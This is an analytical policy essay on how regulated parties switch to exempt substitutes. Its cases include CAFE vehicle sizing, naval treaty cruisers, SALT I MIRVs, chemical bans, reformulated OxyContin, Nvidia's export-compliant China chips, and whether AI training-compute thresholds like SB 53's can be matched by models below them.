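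*Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) simulated competing manufacturers that could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up some acceleration for better fuel economy. According to the news site Science & Enterprise, the simulation included 473 vehicles, and vehicle size increased in 20 of its 21 scenarios. The simulated average size in 2014 rose by 1 to 16 square feet, lowering fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In the University of Michigan's announcement, *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compared the lost savings to the emissions of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

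These numbers are what the model predicts profit-seeking companies would do, and their wide range shows how much they depend on its assumptions. Real vehicles grew less than most of the scenarios implied. Their average footprint increased by about 4% between 2011 and 2022, according to an article in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute. For a vehicle of 50 square feet, that is 2 square feet, near the bottom of the simulated range and over a longer period. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. The same article reports that cars fell from about 65% to 40% of sales over those years, and that regulators estimate larger vehicles and more trucks together raised average emissions by about 10%. The incentive to enlarge vehicles was real, but how much it changed the vehicles on American roads remains uncertain.

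### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in five navies. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The limits covered warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches, and aircraft carriers had a separate cap. Navies could build as many smaller warships as they liked.

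As a result, the navies raced to build cruisers right up to the limit. In 1922, the modern ships closest to it were Britain's Hawkins class, with 7.5-inch guns. By the start of the Second World War, the five navies had built 59 cruisers with eight-inch guns under the treaty rules: 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and Australia, 12 for Japan, and seven each for France and Italy. Most had official displacements between 9,000 and 10,000 tons, bunched much like the Japanese cars. Some of the official figures were false. Italy's Zara class, for example, displaced more than 11,000 tons.

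The navies would have built many cruisers without a treaty. Britain wanted 70 to protect its trade routes, and Japan had designed its first cruisers with eight-inch guns before the treaty was signed. The treaty explains the size of the ships better than their number, though it also freed money that would otherwise have gone to battleships.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 also capped heavy cruisers, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The United States and Japan then designed large cruisers with 15 guns of about six inches, just small enough for the ships to count as "light" cruisers.

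Even so, the Washington treaty largely achieved its main purpose. The United States first proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 built or unfinished battleships and battlecruisers, totaling almost 1.9 million tons, and the final agreement followed that proposal closely. From then until the end of 1936, those navies began only two new battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. The 59 cruisers totaled less than 600,000 tons, and an eight-inch shell weighed about an eighth as much as a 16-inch one. Many of the scrapped battleships were old and would soon have been retired anyway, but the cruisers still offset only a modest part of the reduction.

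Aircraft carriers were arguably the more dangerous replacement. The treaty let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of these, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Navies were already developing carriers, so most of this shift would have happened without the treaty, but the treaty made large hulls available for conversion.

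### Missiles and warheads

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Its Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped launchers on submarines at 710 and 950, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

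Both countries were moving to missiles that could each send several warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), to separate targets. An American Minuteman III carried three, and a Poseidon submarine missile usually carried about ten. By American estimates, which include bombs on aircraft, the United States went from about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1980, and the Soviet Union went from about 2,500 to 6,000.

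Most of the American increase was already on its way before the freeze, which makes the freeze an unlikely cause. The United States first flew both missiles in August 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and had both in service by the spring of 1971. American planners wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day as the freeze, removed much of that reason by limiting those defenses to two sites in each country, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. The Soviet Union first flight-tested its own in 1973 but had begun developing the missiles before the agreement.

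The freeze made MIRVs more valuable. A government that wanted more land-based warheads could no longer build more silos, so it had to put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union replaced many single-warhead SS-11s with SS-19s, which carried six warheads and fitted into silos only slightly larger than the old ones. The agreement probably encouraged this and may have hastened it. But without a freeze, the Soviet Union could have built more launchers and put MIRVs on those too, so the total number of warheads might have been higher.

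Negotiators counted launchers partly because satellite photographs showed silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carried. Each side had also proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, on terms the other was sure to refuse. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version allowed testing to continue, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The negotiators therefore knew they were leaving MIRVs out, but Henry Kissinger, who led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

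Still, the Soviet Union had been adding some 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, and that growth stopped under SALT I, although it may have been about to slow anyway. The limits on missile defenses lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which made later agreements easier to check. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type. START I limited warheads directly in 1991, with inspectors to count them.

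### Saving money and seeking strength

A car manufacturer that redesigns a vehicle to escape a rule wants to spend as little as possible, so it adds only an inch of clearance or just enough weight to reach the next step. It will make larger changes when the difference in cost between the two classes is larger, so a regulator can weaken the incentive to redesign by narrowing that difference.

A navy or a nuclear power tries to be stronger than its rival, so it makes exempt weapons as powerful as it can afford. Narrowing the gap in cost between exempt and restricted weapons would do little to stop it. In both arms races, the rivals had to be willing to accept limits together before the exempt weapons could be restricted. Governments also negotiate the treaties that bind them, so they can leave out whatever they most want to build.

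AI developers have both motives. A company that mainly wants to avoid paperwork might keep a model just below a compute threshold, as Japanese manufacturers kept cars just above a weight step. A company racing to build the most capable model has a reason to cross the threshold and accept the duties, because laws such as SB 53 don't limit training compute. If a law did cap it, that company would have the same reason the navies had to spend on whatever the cap left out.

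## How often does substitution cancel a rule's benefit, and what decides it?

Nobody knows how often substitution cancels a rule's benefit, because researchers have mostly collected the cases that went wrong. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with five groups of chemicals, and in all five the replacement raised new concerns. Such a list would leave out any chemical that companies replaced with something harmless. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because some apparent successes may be failures that toxicologists have not discovered yet, as BPS once was.

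Calculating how often substitution cancels a rule's benefit would require a full list of restricted products, what replaced each one, and how harmful the replacements were. The nearest thing to such a list is the EU's authorisation list, which covers 59 hazardous chemicals or groups of chemicals that companies may use only with permission. Use of these chemicals fell by about 600,000 tonnes, or 45%, between 2010 and 2021, according to an official estimate cited in *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation* (Slunge, Miguel and colleagues, 2023). But the estimate does not show what most companies used instead.

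The best evidence on net effects comes from Scandinavia. *Impact of European chemicals regulation on the industrial use of plasticizers* (Sackmann, Reemtsma and colleagues, 2018) tracked industrial use of chemicals from 2000 to 2014. Swedish use of ten highly hazardous substances fell by about 90%, compared with 20% for a control group of unregulated ones. Among 23 common plasticizers, which are chemicals that soften plastics, companies replaced the regulated ones mostly with chemicals from other families, and some of the replacements were themselves hazardous. The total hazard from plasticizers still fell drastically, for both people and the environment.

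The control group makes it likely that regulation caused much of the decline, although regulators may have picked substances that companies were already giving up. The result on total hazard is less certain. Sackmann and colleagues call it a first comparison, and a new chemical can look safer than an old one simply because fewer people have tested it.

Individual cases can be worse than these averages. European companies cut their use of trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic solvent for cleaning metal, by about 95% between 2010 and 2022. Slunge and colleagues report that most of them switched to perchloroethylene, which has similar hazards. Perchloroethylene was not on the list because the EU classifies it only as a suspected carcinogen. Water-based cleaning and alcohols were also available.

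### Leaded gasoline

For decades, refiners added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The United States began requiring unleaded fuel in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. It then cut the lead allowed in the remaining leaded fuel and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Average blood lead among Americans aged 1 to 74 fell from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during those years, but the reduction of lead in gasoline accounted for most of the fall.

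Refiners still had to prevent knocking, so they replaced lead with more aromatic hydrocarbons, including benzene, which causes leukemia, and an additive called MTBE. MTBE leaked from underground tanks and made well water taste of turpentine. California banned it from 2004, and it often appears, reasonably, on lists of regrettable substitutions. The substitution was nearly complete but offset very little of the benefit, because leaded gasoline had exposed almost everyone to a metal that damages children's brains, while MTBE mainly spoiled water supplies near leaks.

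### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty in effect since 1989, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and solvents. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Their use has since fallen by 99%, according to an assessment by the treaty's scientific panel reported by CNN (2023). Companies had little commercial reason to abandon CFCs worldwide on the treaty's schedule, so the treaty is the obvious cause.

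Manufacturers first switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. By the treaty's ratings, the most common one, HCFC-22, does 5.5% as much ozone damage as the same weight of CFC-11. Manufacturers later moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone.

HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, however, and in 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase them down too. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, expects the amendment to prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries comply. CFCs were mostly even worse for the climate, although people sometimes describe HFCs as a failure of the original treaty. By the treaty's figures, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of CFC-12, which it often replaced, as much as 10,900.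 The switch to HFCs was worse for the climate only in comparison with a switch to refrigerants that barely warm it, such as ammonia.

NOAA expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The recovery is clearest over the Antarctic, where the 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). But the hole varies a lot from year to year, so one small hole is weak evidence of recovery, and elsewhere the measured recovery is still too weak for scientists to be confident in it. The treaty also still lets companies use CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, and some of these CFCs are escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

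### OxyContin and heroin

The best-documented case of a near-complete offset came from a product change, not a rule. OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its drug over 12 hours. People who crushed the pill could get the whole dose at once, and many became addicted or died. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The FDA approved the new pill, but no law required Purdue to make the change.

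Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the new pill, the yearly misuse rate ranged from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost unrelated to misuse rates. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states, by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. The national heroin death rate in 2010 was 1.0 per 100,000.

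Alpert and colleagues apply that relationship to the whole country and calculate that the new pill may have caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40%, but total overdose deaths did not change measurably. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, so other opioid policies are unlikely to have caused it.

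Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data instead. They used a statistical test to find the month between 2009 and 2011 when each trend changed most sharply. The test identified August 2010 for prescriptions of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downward break at that time.

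The offset also depended on how easily people could find heroin. Evans and colleagues sorted states into four groups by their earlier oxycodone supply and heroin deaths. Where both had been high, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster after the pill changed. Combined deaths grew more slowly in the other three groups, so the new pill may have saved lives there. Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationally, a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death. That is a little stronger than their test supports, because they found no change in combined deaths but could have missed a modest one.

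Some medical researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier rise cannot explain why deaths suddenly accelerated that year, and the monthly data make their reply convincing.

Heroin was already illegal rather than exempt, and users switched to it without any company redesigning a product to escape a rule. The case still shows how large an offset can be when a more dangerous substitute is cheap and easy to find.

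### A simple model

Whether substitution cancels a rule's benefit depends on how much activity moves and how harmful it is afterwards. Three quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- d is the share of the regulated activity that the rule removes
- s is the share of that removed activity that moves to exempt designs
- r is the harm of the exempt activity relative to the activity it replaces

Set the original harm at 1. The rule removes d, but exempt designs add back d × s × r. This gives:

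net reduction in harm = d × (1 − s × r)

The offset is the share of a rule's expected benefit that is lost to substitution. It equals s × r, where s is the share of the removed activity that moves to exempt designs and r is how harmful those designs are relative to the regulated ones. Suppose a rule removes 80% of an activity, 60% of the removed activity moves to exempt designs, and these are 90% as harmful. The offset is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so harm falls by 0.8 × 0.46, or about 37%, whereas counting only the regulated activity would give 80%.

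Here is the net reduction for the same rule, with d = 0.8, under other assumptions:

| Share that moves (s) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 44% | 15% | −28% |

The rule increases harm only if s × r is greater than 1. Since s cannot exceed 1, the substitute has to be more harmful than the original. An equally harmful substitute can at most cancel the rule's benefit, though switching still costs money. Harm has to be compared per unit of activity. If a manufacturer needs two kilograms of a new chemical to do the work of one kilogram of the old, r doubles.

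For CFCs, d is 0.99. Even if every user had permanently switched to HCFC-22, kilogram for kilogram, the damage to ozone would have fallen by about 94%. For trichloroethylene, d is 0.95, but s is more than half and r is probably close to 1. If s were 0.8, the net reduction would be only 19%. The bisphenol figures for thermal paper suggest that s is about 0.8, but r is unknown.

With OxyContin, s × r was about 1. Alpert and colleagues note that in a small survey of people in treatment, about 70% of those who had replaced OxyContin with another drug chose heroin. If s was 0.7, r must have been about 1.4, meaning that heroin killed its new users about 1.4 times as often as OxyContin would have. This estimate is only a rough illustration, since people in treatment are not typical and some switched to other opioids, but it fits the general view that heroin is deadlier.

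The model is much harder to apply to rare disasters, because r then has to compare the chance of a catastrophe with each design.

### What makes the offset large or small

A close substitute tends to raise both s and r. According to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, companies can often swap in a chemical of similar structure without changing their equipment, processes or product tests, but the substitute is likely to have similar toxic effects. This makes the overall offset larger than average s times average r. Suppose half of a market has a close substitute, with s and r both at 0.9, and the other half has only a distant one, with both at 0.1. Average s and average r are each 0.5, and multiplying them gives an offset of 25%. The true offset is 41%, because most of the activity that moves goes to the more harmful substitute.

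A substitute can also make a rule possible. The most common rat poisons in the EU fail several of its safety standards, but officials decided in 2017 that there was no suitable alternative, and in 2021 EU countries extended the poisons' authorization to July 2024. Here d was close to zero. Companies applying to keep using trichloroethylene often told regulators that, if refused, they would probably close or leave the EU. They had an interest in saying so, but a rule that leaves companies no alternative can lead to more exceptions, or to relocation.

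The substitute's relative harm depends on whether the danger comes from the same property that makes the product useful. Refrigerators need a gas that absorbs heat as it evaporates. The dangerous ingredient, chlorine, isn't necessary for that, so chemists could remove it. Neonicotinoid insecticides, by contrast, work by attacking insects' nerves, and they harm bees as well as pests. After the EU restricted them, farmers could turn to two newer chemicals that act on the same nerve receptor. Slunge and colleagues cite a review that found both harmful to beneficial insects at realistic doses, and the EU confined one of them to greenhouses in 2022. Another study found that non-chemical methods were available in 78% of the uses it examined. AI models may be closer to insecticides, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help to fix them or to exploit them.

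The burden of complying also matters, since companies switch only when switching costs them less than complying, as it did for the makers of the heavier Japanese cars. If the burden is light, companies may not switch, and then little of the rule's benefit is offset, but the benefit is also small. The EU gives pesticides with the most worrying ingredients shorter approvals and requires officials to compare them with alternatives. By 2018, officials had made 278 comparisons without finding a viable alternative, and Slunge and colleagues blame weak incentives for much of the slow progress. SB 53 also imposes a light burden.

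How long the offset lasts depends on how quickly governments can amend the rule. In the example with a 54% offset, if regulators cover the exempt design after five years and users do not move to another one, the net reduction averages 69% over 20 years. If regulators take 15 years, it averages 48%. Members of the Montreal Protocol can hold a binding vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list, and in 2007 they brought forward the end of HCFCs by about a decade. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries have to ratify, which is partly why HFCs remained uncontrolled for so long.

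Regulators can't amend a rule in time if they don't know what is replacing the regulated product. In the EU, a company has to register a chemical only if it makes or imports at least a tonne a year. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* points out that several replacements, each made in small amounts, can therefore enter the market with little assessment. Even among registered chemicals, Slunge and colleagues found that authorities had reached no final conclusion on about 90%, often because basic data were missing. Similarly, developers below SB 53's threshold report nothing, so California could miss even a large shift to exempt models.

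## How did chip makers respond to export limits on AI chips?

The clearest examples of products redesigned to get around an AI rule are chips, not models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed new chips for China after the first version of the rule and again after the second. The government published exact limits, so it is easy to see which feature Nvidia changed each time.

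### Slower links

The first limit came in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, required a license to sell China any chip that met both of these conditions, and it generally intended to refuse:

- processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation
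- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting memory

Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. But a chip had to meet both conditions, so Nvidia could escape the rule by changing only one. It slowed the links and left the processing performance alone:

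| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Needed a license under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

Nvidia began selling the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach the limit, and Nvidia told AI Business, in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800, a pared-back H100 for export to China. Its links run at 400 GB/s, though the Data Center Dynamics article gave an early figure of about 300 GB/s.

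This was plainly a rule-driven shift. Nvidia already made faster versions of both chips, and no customer would prefer slower links.

### Less computing, more memory

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the link speed test and kept the measure of processing performance, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

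Under the new rule, a data center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For some weaker chips, exporters only had to notify the government in advance, though it could still object. These chips had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density test was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters and a density of about 19. A chip a quarter of that size would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be 19, so it would need a license.

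The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so the new rule covered them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just low enough to avoid even the notice requirement. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s.

Neither version of the rule limited memory, and the H20 had more of it than the H100:

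| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |

For training, a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100. But the H20 can be faster at inference, the use of a trained model. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. An H20 can read that 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, and each reading produces at most one token for a single user. The H20's advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because they share each reading of the parameters and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

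Inference became more important after the bureau wrote the rule. Newer models compute for longer before they answer, and developers train them partly by having them generate and check huge numbers of answers. The H20 was therefore more useful for building advanced models than its TPP suggested.

### From fixed limits to licenses

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Sales stopped, but the Trump administration reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

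The administration went further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China the H200, which has as much computing power as the H100 and much more memory. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. A company's exports of a product to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export.

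AMD's MI325X is very close to the new limit, with a TPP of 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The government fitted the limit to the chip, so this is not bunching. AMD was selling the MI325X before the rule existed, and the rule gives it as an example of what qualifies. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it came out, so a new chip designed just for China would not qualify.

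Even so, few H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China also required its own import licenses. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

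On November 17, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) thinks Beijing had refused most deliveries in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

Two days later, a new rule on renting chips abroad took effect. The bureau had noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will give Chinese companies computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings.

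The limit of 12 million TPP is the combined TPP of about 758 H200s. It caps the computing power a customer can use at one time, not the total over a training run, so a customer could stay below it and still train a large model by taking longer.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known product of the compliant chips is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure covers only the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips.

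Some people doubted these numbers, but they are plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

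According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours to train on H100s and performed similarly to DeepSeek's model or worse. Dividing each model's training compute by its chip-hours gives about 327 trillion operations per second for each of DeepSeek's H800s and 341 trillion for each of Meta's H100s. DeepSeek therefore got about 96% as much work out of each chip, despite the slower links between chips. This was partly because it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But the result suggests that slow links were not much of an obstacle for a skilled team.

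*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it was trained on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the 2023 revision. The model shows that the 2022 limit was badly drawn, but it provides little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without any chips of that class.

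### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's own account, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives this some support. It credits the model's low cost to designing the software and hardware setup together. For example, DeepSeek's engineers avoided a common method of splitting each layer of a model among several chips because it needs fast links between them. They would have had less reason to avoid it with H100s, which have faster links.

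The larger savings, however, came from methods that developers everywhere were pursuing. Google researchers had worked on mixture-of-experts models since 2017 with no shortage of chips, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers. Even a company with plenty of chips wants to get more from each one, because it can then train a better model for the same money. Most of DeepSeek's efficiency gains would therefore probably have happened without the export limits, although scarcity may have made the work more urgent.

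More chips would almost certainly have helped DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* found that DeepSeek-V3 fits the usual relationship between a model's size, data and training cost, so DeepSeek could have applied the same methods to a larger run. Its chief executive complained in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. DeepSeek also published its methods, which let American companies use them on far larger clusters. A chip shortage can encourage a company to find better methods, but that may not put it ahead of a rival that has both the methods and the chips.

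### How much of the benefit was lost?

The export controls were meant to deny China computing power, so how much sales of exempt chips offset them depends on how many purchases moved to those chips and how useful the chips were.

In the first year, sales of the A800 and H800 offset most of the export limits' effect. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other affected countries had consistently provided about 20–25% of its data center revenue in recent quarters, so nearly all purchases must have moved to these two chips. If they were 80–95% as useful for training as the restricted chips, the offset was roughly 75–95%.

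For training, the H20 was a much weaker substitute. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the license requirement stopped sales. That was 12% of its data center revenue, about half of the earlier share. Because an H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power, half the share gives an offset of about 8% for training. The offset may be twice that, because H20s were cheaper and each dollar bought more of them. For inference, where the chips were about equally useful, the offset was probably at least 50%.

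By late 2026, redesigning chips had hardly offset the effect of the export limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips, which were not exempt from the limits, to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported in data center revenue.

Chinese developers had other ways to get computing power. Technopolis News claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centers abroad, on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bans from China. It does not describe these signs, so the claim calls for caution. China also makes its own chips, and SemiAnalysis rated Huawei's Ascend 910B between Nvidia's A100 and H100. But the 2022 rule also restricted chip-making machines, which made it harder for China to produce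 such chips in large numbers.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China suggests that substitution did not cancel out the effect of the controls. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had about 15%. The controls don't account for the whole gap, since American companies were also spending far more on data centers. The figures are also now well over a year old and don't include all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

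### How chips differ from models

Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them. The manufacturer fixes a chip's top speed at the factory, so a laboratory can test a sample before export. A model's training compute is harder to check because it appears only in the records of the developer and its cloud provider, and anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it. Chips are still hard to control because buyers can smuggle them or rent them abroad.

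AI chips also have very few makers. The bureau could write to Nvidia about a single chip, and its 2026 rule names just two products as examples. Many more companies can train or modify an AI model, including some a regulator may not know about. Export rules are also exempt from the usual requirement for public comment, so the bureau could replace a bad limit within a year, while state legislators would usually need longer.

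The export controls also differ from SB 53 in purpose, since the United States wanted to keep computing power from a military rival, not to make chips safer. Nvidia had billions of dollars to gain from redesigning its chips because it faced a near-total ban on sales that brought in about a fifth of its data center revenue. AI developers have far less to gain from avoiding SB 53's light duties, so they probably wouldn't go as far as Nvidia did.

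## How can a model below a training-compute threshold match one above it?

Nvidia's H20 chip stayed below a limit on processing power but was still good at inference, which the limit didn't cover. A training-compute threshold can fail in a similar way, because a model's ability depends on how well the developer uses the compute and on what happens after training, as well as on the amount of compute. Some techniques cut the compute needed for a given ability by perhaps half, and others may cut it by 90% or more.

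### Why regulators still start with compute

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk because the links between the two are imperfect. More compute lowers a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text it has not seen. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. The last link is especially loose, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

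They prefer training compute to the alternatives partly because it tracks cost. In 2024 they estimated that computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups. Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer could make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it less able, but training it with less compute usually does make it less able.

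An imprecise compute threshold does less harm if regulators can make exceptions for individual models. Under the EU AI Act, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk. SB 53 has no such procedure, so its threshold has to be more accurate.

### Better algorithms and data

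Compute is a good guide to ability only while training methods stay the same, and researchers keep finding designs, training procedures and data that produce the same ability with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued in 2024 that they would do this without any regulation. Unlike banks, which generally want to grow even when larger banks face stricter rules, AI companies want to cut compute anyway because it is a cost. The essay concluded that a threshold works against the industry's trend toward using less compute. Most of that trend is not a response to the rule, which only adds one more reason to economize.

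The compute needed for a given ability falls each year, but nobody knows precisely how fast. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) has the newest overall estimate, which includes gains from training after the main run. Its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

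Take an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C = 10^26 / g^t

| Yearly fall (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

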